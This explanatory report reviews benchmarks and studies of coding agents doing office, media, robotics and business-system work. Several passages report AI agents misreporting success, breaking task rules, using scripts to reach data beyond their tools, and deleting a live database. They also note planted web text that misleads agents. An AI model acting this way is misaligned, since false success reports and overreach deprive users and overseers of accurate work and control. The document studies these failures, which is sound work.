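SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the strongest models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". In June, Digital Applied (2026) listed a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That leaves 25 failures out of 500, so if OpenAI's audit is right that 82 problems are faulty, the model must have passed at least 57 of them. It probably guessed what the tests checked for or knew the solutions from training.

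The top score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was close to the maximum in October, at 87.64% (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026). Version 3.0, released in July, replaced the tasks with 74 harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% on it, compared with 78.9% on version 2.1.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August. The organisers used Anthropic's method to set the resources, gave every task an eight-hour limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Fable 5's score in Claude Code rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, but Opus 4.8 gained only 2.5 points and Sonnet 5 lost 2.2. Because the tasks, tests and limits all changed together, these figures can't show which change mattered most.

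The version number now shows what developers have to do after an update. If the first digit changes, they must run their agents again, but if the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved results. Version 4.1, for instance, has the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a separate leaderboard, gives margins of roughly 3 points either way for repeated runs. If Artificial Analysis' scores have similar margins, the order of its top three could be due to chance.

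## Using a coding agent on problems that are not programming

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mostly test software work, but the invoice job is office work. The company cares about whether the right customers get a correct reminder, not about the agent's scripts.

Suppose one of the four customers left a voicemail, and an employee saved it next to the ledger as `voicemail.wav`. The model can't process audio, but it can run a speech-recognition program to transcribe the message to a text file, then search that file for an invoice number or a promised payment date. This works because the useful information is in the words. The transcript wouldn't show whether the customer sounded furious.

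### The same model with and without a sandbox

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues released LLM-in-Sandbox, a broad test of whether access to a computer helps models with non-programming problems. Each model answered the same questions both directly and in a loop with a sandbox. In the loop, it had internet access, up to 100 turns and three tools: one to run shell commands, one to view and edit files, and one to end the task. To stop models from looking up published answers, the researchers reworded the problems and checked a sample of runs by hand.

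The questions came from six existing benchmarks. They included 30 competition maths problems, 650 physics problems, 450 chemistry questions and 500 medical questions. Another 100 questions each required reading about 100,000 tokens of documents. The other 300 tested whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a limit on length. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the model had the sandbox.

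| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
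| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Average | +5.1 | +4.7 | +2.6 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +3.9 |

The sandbox raised 34 of the 42 scores and lowered eight. Four of the losses were for Qwen3-4B, the only model Cheng and colleagues class as weak. The other four were for strong models. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 both lost at least five points in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points on instruction following. Cheng and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that strong models achieve "consistent performance gains across all evaluated domains". Their claim is also partly circular, because they define a strong model as one that does better with the sandbox than without it. Many of the smaller changes could be chance.

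The results do show a narrower benefit from the sandbox, which helped all seven models with physics and all but the smallest with maths. In biomedicine it made no difference on average. The models also took the fewest turns in that subject, 6.5 per question, which the researchers interpret as a failure to use the computer fully. A simpler explanation is that questions about medical knowledge require little computation.

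Newer models still gain from tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's published results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 42.7% to 60.0% with tools, according to DeepSeek's own figures, quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Claude's tools included web search as well as code execution, so these gains don't show how much a shell and files contribute.

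### Fetching, filing and computing

Cheng and colleagues sorted the models' commands into three uses. The first is fetching something from outside, such as a software package, which was most common in chemistry, at 18.4% of turns. The second is reading and writing files, which was common with long documents. The third is computation, which made up 43.4% of turns in maths.

Computation also helped with tasks outside mathematics. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no word in common. The model's first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters and used "the" twice. It then wrote a script that combined parts of sentences and found 363 sets that met both conditions. The script could check only length and repeated words, so the sentences' accuracy and style still depended on the model.

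Each of the three uses appeared in less than 3% of Qwen3-4B's turns, although the model averaged 23.7 turns, compared with 12.6 for the other models.

When models had the sandbox, putting the long documents in files instead of the prompt raised the average score from 35.6% to 49.6%. Most of that gain came from Claude, which rose from 11.9% to 61.8%, and DeepSeek, which rose from 16.8% to 63.8%. Both had scored about 60% with the documents in the prompt and no sandbox, so they could read them there. They probably scored low with both the sandbox and the documents in the prompt because each run could use only about 131,000 tokens, and the documents took up 100,000 of them, leaving little room for commands and their results. The three weakest scorers with files, including both Qwen models, did slightly better with the text in the prompt.

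Files also saved tokens on these questions. Qwen3-Coder used about 13,000 tokens per question instead of 103,000. Across all six domains, the four models measured used 16% to 51% fewer tokens with the sandbox, but the whole saving came from the long documents. On the other five domains combined, the same models used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens with the sandbox as when answering directly.

### Training a model to use the sandbox

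Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-Coder by reinforcement learning on reading tasks instead of programming tasks. The tasks came from sources such as encyclopaedias, fiction, news and exams. The researchers put the background text in files, splitting long texts across several files and adding unrelated files if a text filled only one. The model had to find the relevant text and write its answer to another file, and its reward depended on that answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same kind of tasks without a sandbox.

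Here are some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before training | Trained without a sandbox | Trained with a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, using the sandbox | 32.5% | 33.1% | 53.3% |
| Chemistry, using the sandbox | 49.3% | 50.4% | 63.3% |
| Instructions, using the sandbox | 29.0% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| Maths, answering directly | 46.0% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Chemistry, answering directly | 56.4% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
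| Instructions, answering directly | 33.7% | 35.3% | 33.7% |

After training with the sandbox, Qwen3-4B did better with it than without it in all six domains, and its average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0. Its earlier losses therefore came more from using the sandbox poorly than from having access to it.

The training also improved some answers that the model gave without a sandbox, but the gains were small. Scores for these answers rose by 5 points in maths and by no more than 2 in any other domain. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to organise and check its reasoning. Phrases such as "let's verify" became almost twice as common in these answers, although this doesn't show that the checks were correct.

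Qwen3-Coder, which already used the sandbox well, gained 12.2 points on long-document tasks. Its instruction-following scores fell slightly, with and without the sandbox.

Training Qwen3-4B on software repair instead raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 17.4%. In the sandbox, however, its physics score fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and its maths score rose only to 36.5%. Learning to repair software did little to help this small model use a computer for other problems, while learning to search through files for an answer helped more.

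### Video and audio as transcripts and still images

A multimodal model such as Gemini can take in a video or a recording directly. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents that accept only text and images can also answer questions about such files. They put the media files in a sandbox and gave the agent the question and the file names.

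The agent typically starts with ffprobe, which reports a file's length and format. It then uses ffmpeg to extract the soundtrack and still images, and Whisper to turn speech into text. The agent can then read the transcript and look at only the images it needs. Coding agents used far fewer tokens than the multimodal models on average because they never loaded the whole recording.

In one question, the agent received a photo of a campus sign and an audio guide to a sports facility, and had to find the distance between the two places. It identified Baylor University from the photo. The first speech-recognition program it tried failed on the recording. The agent also tried to find the original on YouTube, which the researchers marked as breaking the rules. It then installed Whisper and used it to get the name of a gym in Plano, Texas, from the recording. From the two locations, it calculated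 the correct distance, 169 km.

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two columns of scores use the model's two highest settings for reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, high, without images | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA (facts from several kinds of media) | 75.0% | 61.4% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| LVOmniBench (long videos) | 57.0% | 58.0% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
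| VideoZeroBench (hard video questions) | 27.6% | 27.2% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| SocialOmni, level 1 (social perception) | 75.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 leads on OmniGAIA only at the highest effort setting, and one setting lower it trails Gemini. Removing its ability to view images didn't lower its OmniGAIA score, so many of the questions can apparently be answered from words alone, including text that software extracts from video frames. On long videos, removing images lowered the score by 17 points, and Gemini scored higher even when the agent could view images. A coding agent can therefore answer many questions about video without watching it, but these results don't show that it understands video as well as Gemini does.

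Written procedures, called skills, also raised GPT-5.4's score on OmniGAIA at high effort, from 61.4% to as much as 76.7%. The best skills came from a separate agent that studied logs of earlier runs and wrote down what had tended to work or fail. They beat skills written by people. *SkillsBench* found that skills agents wrote for themselves lowered success. The results may differ because the agent writing the skills here had a large record of real attempts to draw on. Chen and colleagues report the gain on a single benchmark, and it could be smaller elsewhere.

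The researchers also trained two open models to work this way. Part of the reward system penalised a model for answering a question about video or audio without using any media tool. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 53.0% on long videos after training, up from 33.0% before training, when it was simply given a transcript and up to 512 frames.

### Making and editing media

Producing a video is harder than answering a question about one. Chen and colleagues wrote 50 media-processing tasks, such as cutting a 90-minute football match down to a highlight clip of one player. The best agents, all using GPT-5.5, passed 24% of the tasks. The highest average score among them was 0.71 out of 1, so that agent's failed attempts must have averaged at least 0.6, not far below the pass mark of 0.7.

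Agents built on late-2026 models do well at making videos from scratch. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents an hour to produce each of 239 videos with code. Claude Opus 5.5 met every core requirement in 76.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 74.5%.

Many of the failures came from poor planning. The agent left no playable video in 224 of 2,151 runs. In 169 of those, the final rendering started too late, ran too slowly or never started. Opus 5.5 delivered every video and typically finished 24 minutes early.

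The agents viewed frames from their own videos in 95% of runs, but those that looked more often didn't make better videos. In their final reports, they also often claimed checks that didn't hold up. Viewing a frame is a weaker check than running a test, because the model has to notice the fault itself. The videos were scored by AI judges, whose ranking of the nine agents closely matched people's preferences, though the judges agreed with people on only 73% of individual pairs.

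An agent that edits an existing video must also preserve everything it was not asked to change. *AVCodeEdit* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on this kind of editing. The best score was 86.7% on checks of the requested changes, but only 58.6% on checks of content that should have stayed the same. Requests that involved sound were harder than purely visual ones, and those that linked sound to picture were hardest. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed 89.2% of the visual checks on requested changes but 71.7% of those that linked sound and picture.

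The low preservation scores are partly due to the rules of *AVCodeEdit*, which required agents to rebuild the pictures and most of the sound in code without copying anything from the original. In ordinary editing, ffmpeg can copy an untouched scene exactly. The benchmark is therefore a hard test of turning a recording into code, and it probably understates how well the same agent could trim a clip or replace a caption.

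### Programs that control a robot

A coding agent can also write a program that solves a whole class of physical problems. For example, a robot fetching a block from behind others must decide which ones to move, then find grasps and movements that avoid collisions. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 simulated environments of this kind.

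Each agent worked in a sandbox with Python, two scientific libraries and no internet. It could reset the simulator, try a movement and see the result, with a budget of $20 for model use. The researchers then froze each agent's program and ran it, without a language model, on 100 layouts the agent hadn't seen.

Existing planners, which rely on rules and skills that experts wrote by hand, were available for 16 of the environments. They solved 47% of the layouts. Programs written by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%, those by Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 82%, and those by Codex with GPT-6 Astra solved 95%. The programs were also faster. Astra's averaged 0.5 seconds of computation per layout and Opus 5's averaged 2.1 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

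Being able to run experiments seems to explain much of this. Across all 28 environments, a program that Opus 5 wrote in one go succeeded about 7% of the time. When a fixed procedure ran each version and reported errors back to the model, success rose to 28%. In Claude Code, where Opus 5 chose its own experiments, it reached 74%, even though it couldn't read the simulator's source code, as it could in the other two methods. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning in the two simpler methods.

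One simulator reported where objects were but not where the robot's hand was. Opus 5 had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm into different positions and used the cube's location to correct its model of the arm. The average error on those measurements fell from 38.9 millimetres to 1.8. This is the same cycle as in the late-fee example, with a measurement from the simulator in place of a failed test.

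The agents could also settle on a rule that worked only for the cases they had tried. In a sorting task, Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the data, which worked with four cubes but failed on every layout with twenty. Sweeping or pouring many small objects remained difficult, and Astra averaged 65% in the hardest group of environments.

The simulator supplied exact information about every object, so these results are weak evidence of how a real robot would perform when working from a camera image. They do carry over to some other simulated problems. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to control simulated fluid flows in seven environments. The choice of model again made a large difference, with Codex averaging a normalised score of 1.13, more than twice Gemini's 0.50.

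### What has to survive in the files

In nearly all of these successes, the agent could turn the inputs into files without losing what the task needed, and software could compute or check some of the steps. Maths problems and robot positions meet both conditions, while medical questions usually meet only the first.

Whether a text version of an input keeps enough information depends on the task. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) concludes that transcripts preserve most of what matters in speech, but that converting images and video to text loses spatial and temporal details.

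*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 professional tasks with files such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays. Claude Fable 5.2 earned 73.3% of the available marks and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%. On the harder criteria, which earlier models often failed, they earned 56.6% and 54.3%.

Removing Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images didn't change its score on GDPval, an older test of professional work, because scripts could extract everything it needed. On *MKA*, its score on the harder criteria fell by about 5.9 points, and it produced 40% more output tokens as it tried to make up for the missing tool with code. These workarounds recovered some information from clean drawings but failed on photographs and medical images.

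Singh and colleagues found that agents tend to turn documents into plain text or run character-recognition software, even though the models can view the pages themselves. If one of the forty invoices were a photo with "paid in cash" handwritten across it, an agent that extracted only the printed text could send a reminder to a customer who had already paid.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested agents on an office-skills exam. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8%, 32.6 points more than the same model scored in a single response. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, a gain of 16.4 points. The agents had more tools, more attempts and a different harness, so it's unclear which of these helped most. Their code ran without errors in 98% to 99% of cases, but they still lost marks for details such as a wrong style name or colour value. A script could have checked many of these details, but the agent would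 have had to identify what to check.

Sandbox restrictions may also affect performance. In *Imaging-101* (2026), agents reconstructed scientific images from raw measurements. Claude Code, which could install any software it needed, solved 32 of 57 tasks, while the best model in a more restricted sandbox solved 17. The two setups also differed in how they organised the work, so the extra freedom may explain only part of the gap.

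In all of these tests, a failed attempt wasted only time and tokens. If the robot dropped a cube, the agent could reset the simulator and try again. An agent usually can't do this on tasks that change live systems, even if every input is a file and every step is easy to compute.

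## Acting on business software, websites and desktops

Suppose the company replaces `ledger.csv` with an online accounting system that its bookkeepers open in a browser. The agent still has to mark invoice 1001 as overdue, but it no longer has a file to edit. It can reach the invoice by using code to access the system's API or database, by working through the structure of the web page, or by clicking and typing on the screen.

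| Route | What the model receives | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| API | `{"number": 1001, "status": "unpaid"}` | `PATCH /invoices/1001 {"status": "overdue"}` |
| Page structure | `[e41] menu "Status", value "Unpaid"` | `select e41 "Overdue"` |
| Screen | An image of the page | `click 812 344`, then a click on "Overdue" |

The page route relies on the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, fields and menus that browsers and desktop programs maintain for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry has a role, a name, a current value and the operations it supports. The harness turns `e41` into an action on that menu, so the model doesn't have to find the menu in an image.

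### What each route covers and checks

The screen has the widest coverage, because an agent can use almost anything a person can see and click. The accessibility tree covers only what an application exposes, and can lack custom-drawn content and list items that haven't appeared on screen yet (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid Computer Use*). An API covers only the operations its developers published. For example, companies use ServiceNow to run their IT support. People build workflows in it by dragging and dropping, but its public API offers no equivalent (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*).

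The routes also differ in how they report errors. If a script misspells a field name, the API normally returns an error message. A misplaced click returns only another screenshot, and the model has to detect from the image that the wrong menu is open. But an API can also report success when nothing has changed. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, a feature that depends on browser cookies. When agents requested this with code, the server returned 200, the standard success code, but the user did not change. Agents with a shell failed all of these tasks, while agents with a browser needed two clicks and succeeded 95% of the time.

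Clicks are also risky because the screen can change after the model receives the screenshot. If a dialog opens over the status menu, the click at (812, 344) may land on a button in that dialog. Before each click, the HCU interface, built by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, compares the current window layout with the last screenshot and blocks the click if they differ. For actions through the accessibility tree, it checks that a reference such as `e41` still points to the same element.

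A script that writes directly to the database can bypass the application's rules, such as a ban on changing invoices from a closed month. The API usually enforces those rules and the account's permissions. A web page or desktop interface may also show warnings meant for people, such as a notice that a customer disputes the invoice, but an agent can click "Continue" anyway. Web pages can also contain text planted to mislead the agent.

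Bechard and colleagues consider the login the best place to set limits. In their ServiceNow tests, 97.3% of the tool calls from one shell agent were `curl` requests to the API. Approving commands by name would protect little, because an agent allowed to run `curl` can reach the whole API. A login that can change only an invoice's status would limit all three routes. Narrow tools don't provide the same protection if the login behind them has broad rights. On 12 tasks, agents restricted to ready-made tools created scripts that ran on ServiceNow's own server and used them to reach data that no tool offered.

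### Code against clicks on business tasks

Bechard and colleagues gave agents 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (which hosts software projects) and ERPNext (which handles sales, stock and accounts). A shell agent called the systems' APIs with code, while a browser agent could read the accessibility tree and take screenshots. For tasks that changed a record, a program checked the system afterwards.

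| Model | Browser: success | Cost per task | Seconds | Shell: success | Cost per task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 123 | 72.7% | $0.56 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 114 | 78.7% | $1.22 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 117 | 73.5% | $0.19 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 106 | 77.5% | $0.09 | 54 |

Three of the four models did about equally well by either route, but code was always cheaper and faster. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which has an interest in the result, but they adapted their ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks for browser agents, so the choice of tasks probably didn't favour code.

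Agents limited to off-the-shelf MCP tools succeeded on only 33% to 39% of tasks, partly because 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that none of the 83 tools provided. Replacing all the tools with a single one that could send any request to the API raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 32.9% to 73.5%, at a cost of $0.15 per task. On short tasks like these, an agent apparently needs flexible access to the API more than it needs a shell. A shell would help more with bulk work, such as updating forty invoices in a loop.

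Agents did about equally well with code and with a browser on most types of task, with no clear difference between the two. Code worked better when the agent had to fill in many fields. Agents created the right ServiceNow record 89% of the time with code, compared with 67% in the browser. The browser worked better when the page already displayed the answer, such as GitLab's ranking of contributors, which a script has to reconstruct from the project's history.

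A company that uses an agent for recurring work, such as sending monthly reminders, needs it to handle every version of the task. Both routes are less reliable at this than their average success rates suggest. The ServiceNow benchmark contains ten versions of each type of task, with different records and values. With Opus 4.6, the shell agent succeeded 79% of the time on average but handled all ten versions of only 41% of the task types. With Sonnet 4.6, it handled all ten versions of only 9%.

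Code had a larger advantage in ERP-Bench, a set of 300 longer tasks that Rana and Ivanov (2026) describe in *Anchor* (not the coding benchmark of the same name). The tasks run in Odoo, an open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which keeps a company's sales, purchases, stock, staff records and accounts in one place. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts by writing code ($5.37 per task), 44.3% through the page structure ($76.88) and 38.3% through the screen ($32.71).

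The gap comes partly from how the agents reached Odoo and partly from how they could work out a plan. Most tasks require finding the cheapest plan that meets every deadline and supplier rule. The coding agent could write a program to calculate that plan, while the other two had no coding tools and had to work it out in text.

### Combining the routes, and OSWorld

An agent with both a shell and a browser could in principle choose the better one for each task. On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, the shell agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the shell agent failed. Always picking the right agent would have raised success from about 73% to 89.1%, though some of that gain would come from having two attempts.

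When Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both a shell and a browser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%, no better than with either alone. It used the browser for 82% of its calls, and often took 30 to 50 calls to set a filter that the shell-only agent produced with a few requests. Opus 4.6 chose between the tools better and scored 83.0%, compared with 79.1% with the shell alone and 77.6% with the browser alone. The researchers recommend starting with the API and switching to the browser only for the kinds of task that need it.

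Developers can also train models to use both. *UltraCUA* (2025) attributes its model's gains to mixing clicks with tool calls. *OS-Helix* (2026) treats clicks and code as two ways of changing the same state. At each step, the model chooses from

*A*<sub>GUI</sub> ∪ *A*<sub>meta</sub> ∪ *A*<sub>code</sub>

where *A*<sub>GUI</sub> contains clicks and keystrokes, *A*<sub>meta</sub> contains actions such as ending the task, and *A*<sub>code</sub> contains Python and shell code.

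The usual test of desktop work is OSWorld, which dates from April 2024 and runs agents on real desktop software. The original tasks take a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on this version using the screen alone. The best system reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

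*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to follow instructions in a PDF, find the right amount on messy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but on these tasks it earned 54.8% of the available credit and passed every checkpoint in only 20.6% of them. Agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped final checks, rather than because they couldn't click or code. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own mistakes.

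Newer models perform considerably better. Wang and colleagues tested HCU, which adds the accessibility tree and the screen to an agent's own coding tools. CUA Driver, an open-source interface, also offers all three.

| Interface | Model | Partial score | Tasks completed in full | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screen-based loop | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | $28.43 |
| HCU | Claude Opus 5 | 72.1% | 35.2% | $22.67 |
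| CUA Driver | GPT-6 Astra | 68.8% | 31.5% | $10.05 |
| HCU | GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 32.4% | $10.03 |

The figures for the standard loop come from the official leaderboard, so that comparison isn't fully controlled. The comparison with CUA Driver is better controlled, but the difference in completed tasks is about one task in 108.

The researchers also removed parts of HCU when testing GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld. Without the accessibility tree, the score fell from 65.6% to 62.8%. Without the screen, it stayed about the same, at 66.1%, but the agent needed 12% more steps. The agent always kept its coding tools, so these tests don't measure how much code contributes. Models also differ in how often they use each interface. Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its desktop calls and still scored 71.6%, while GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80%.

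Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% for partial credit and 41.7% for full completion on a version of OSWorld 2.0 with modified tasks and grading. Claude Fable 5.2's result on part of OSWorld 2.1 isn't directly comparable. Models have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, in a simulation of response times, the new model scored 72.6% for partial credit at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

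### The Odoo case study

Ivanov and colleagues studied how an agent behaves when it has easy access to a business system but must follow a company's rules. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, with products, vendors, prices and delivery times. The harness provided only a shell as a tool. The agent received database credentials and examples of five of Odoo's data models but no full documentation, so it had to explore the system by running code.

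In one task, a customer orders 40 office chairs with a seven-day deadline and a $12,000 budget, and another orders 30 with a ten-day deadline and a $9,000 budget. The agent must decide how many chairs to take from stock and how many to manufacture, keep purchasing costs low and preserve a gross margin of at least 25%. It may not raise the list price. After each run, a verifier compared the final database with the correct outcome to check whether the agent had satisfied the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records properly and followed the policy.

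Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on a first set of ten easy scenarios, which involved jobs such as entering an order, choosing the cheapest vendor and issuing an invoice. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then attempted 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. As the number of constraints grew, the agents first found workable but needlessly expensive plans, then began to break the constraints. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in its API calls and scored lower.

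The clearest failure came from a rule to buy only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent guessed it from the name. Simplified, its filter and a correct one look like this:

```python
# The agent's method: look for certain words in the name
words = ["American", "Northern", "Catalyst"]
allowed = [v for v in vendors if any(w in v.name for w in words)]

# A correct method: read the country field
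allowed = [v for v in vendors if v.country_code == "US"]
```

The first filter runs without an error and returns a plausible list, but it would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and reject a Texan one called Smith Tools. Ivanov and colleagues call this a lazy heuristic because the agent understood the rule but wrote code that didn't implement it.

In another scenario, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. Its code was sound, but it assumed without evidence that such boards must be in a fridge. It searched for a storage location of that name, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse with the others.

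Sometimes the agent ignored a rule. It granted an employee scattered days of leave although the policy required consecutive ones. In purchasing tasks, it looked up the margin and delivery rules correctly and then left them out of its plan.

The fourth failure, overconfidence, accompanied the others. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the state of the database.

### Errors in code and errors in the task

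Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the feedback the agent receives. If the agent had misspelled `country_code`, Python would have raised an exception and the agent could have corrected the name. Odoo also rejects malformed requests, but it has no record of a rule that exists only in the prompt. Buying from a Canadian vendor is a valid operation in Odoo, so the agent receives only an order confirmation.

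The researchers also suggest that training on code, where passing tests usually means the job is done, teaches models to treat running without errors as success. The case study doesn't test this. Odoo wouldn't warn a person who filtered vendors by name either, so the missing feedback may be enough to explain the result. The ServiceNow tests by Bechard and colleagues give some support to this simpler explanation. Successful and failed runs had similar rates of API errors, and agents generally recovered from the errors they received.

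A developer can supply some of the missing feedback by turning a rule into a check. After the agent has placed its orders, a script could look up each vendor's country and raise an error if any is outside the United States. In the invoice job, a script could compare each invoice marked overdue with its due date and payment record. But someone has to write the check correctly, because if the agent writes it with the same list of words, it will pass even if the work is wrong.

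### Later tests on business systems

The case study is small, and both of its models date from 2025. ERP-Bench is a larger follow-up in the same system, with five newer models and more than 16,000 attempts. Across all three routes combined, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. These averages include open models that performed much worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When an attempt met every constraint, its plan was usually close to the best one. As in the case study, agents failed on hard tasks mainly by breaking rules, not by choosing an expensive plan.

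*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested agents on work that spans several applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. Agents had to find the right API operations themselves and follow company policies, sometimes among misleading records. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 9.9%. The tasks were solvable, since even small models scored around 80% to 100% when given hints about where to look.

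False reports of success were common here too. Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. A model given a list of 12 emails would often process only some of them and then report that it had finished. The same mistake in the invoice job would leave some customers without a reminder, and the employee would have no reason to check for omissions.

Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on 657 of the private tasks and measures the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of a task's guardrails. On this more generous measure, Claude Fable 5 led in July with 48.6%. Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 79.3%, according to its *AutomationBench-AA* page.

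Without the penalty for breaking rules, Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of the objectives, so violations lower its score by about 15 points. Several small, older models average 0.00 violations per task, probably because they accomplish very little, so counting violations alone would be a poor measure. Scores are lower on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which gives no partial credit. The best model completes 68% of the operations tasks, 46% of the customer support tasks and 43% of the human resources tasks.

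Results from these simulated companies suggest that the weakness in the case study has become smaller but still exists, though they can't show how often agents make such mistakes in real companies. A newer benchmark, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), grades both the work an agent completes and the harm it causes across ten simulated business systems.

### Who uses coding agents for office work

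People are adopting agents without waiting for higher scores. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations. Codex was originally a programming tool, so both figures start from a low base. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. That figure counts requests whether or not Codex succeeded.

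Anthropic studied Claude Cowork, a version of its coding agent for people who don't want to use a terminal. In 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and compiling reports, made up 33.4% of use. Writing and other content made up 16.4% and software development 8.7% (Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026)). Software's share is low partly because developers mostly use Claude Code for that work. An automated system assigned the categories. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it sampled each hour, so the figures are shares of use and don't measure growth.

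Neither company measured how often the finished work was correct. Many of these new users can't read the scripts their agent writes, so they are unlikely to notice when a script filters vendors by name.

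## How actions with side effects go wrong

If a model wrongly tells an employee that invoice 1001 is unpaid, the employee can check before acting. An agent that acts on the same mistake marks the invoice as overdue and emails the customer a demand for money they don't owe. The accounting system lists the invoice as overdue until someone corrects it, so next month's billing job may add a late fee.

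Later steps in the same run can also make an earlier mistake worse. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the live database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had first created duplicates by mistake and was trying to remove them. Amazon's cloud service restored the data in about a day.

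### Five causes

Damaging actions have at least five causes, leaving aside instructions that an attacker plants:

| Cause | What happens | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acts on a different object from the one it should | It marks invoice 1010 instead of 1001 |
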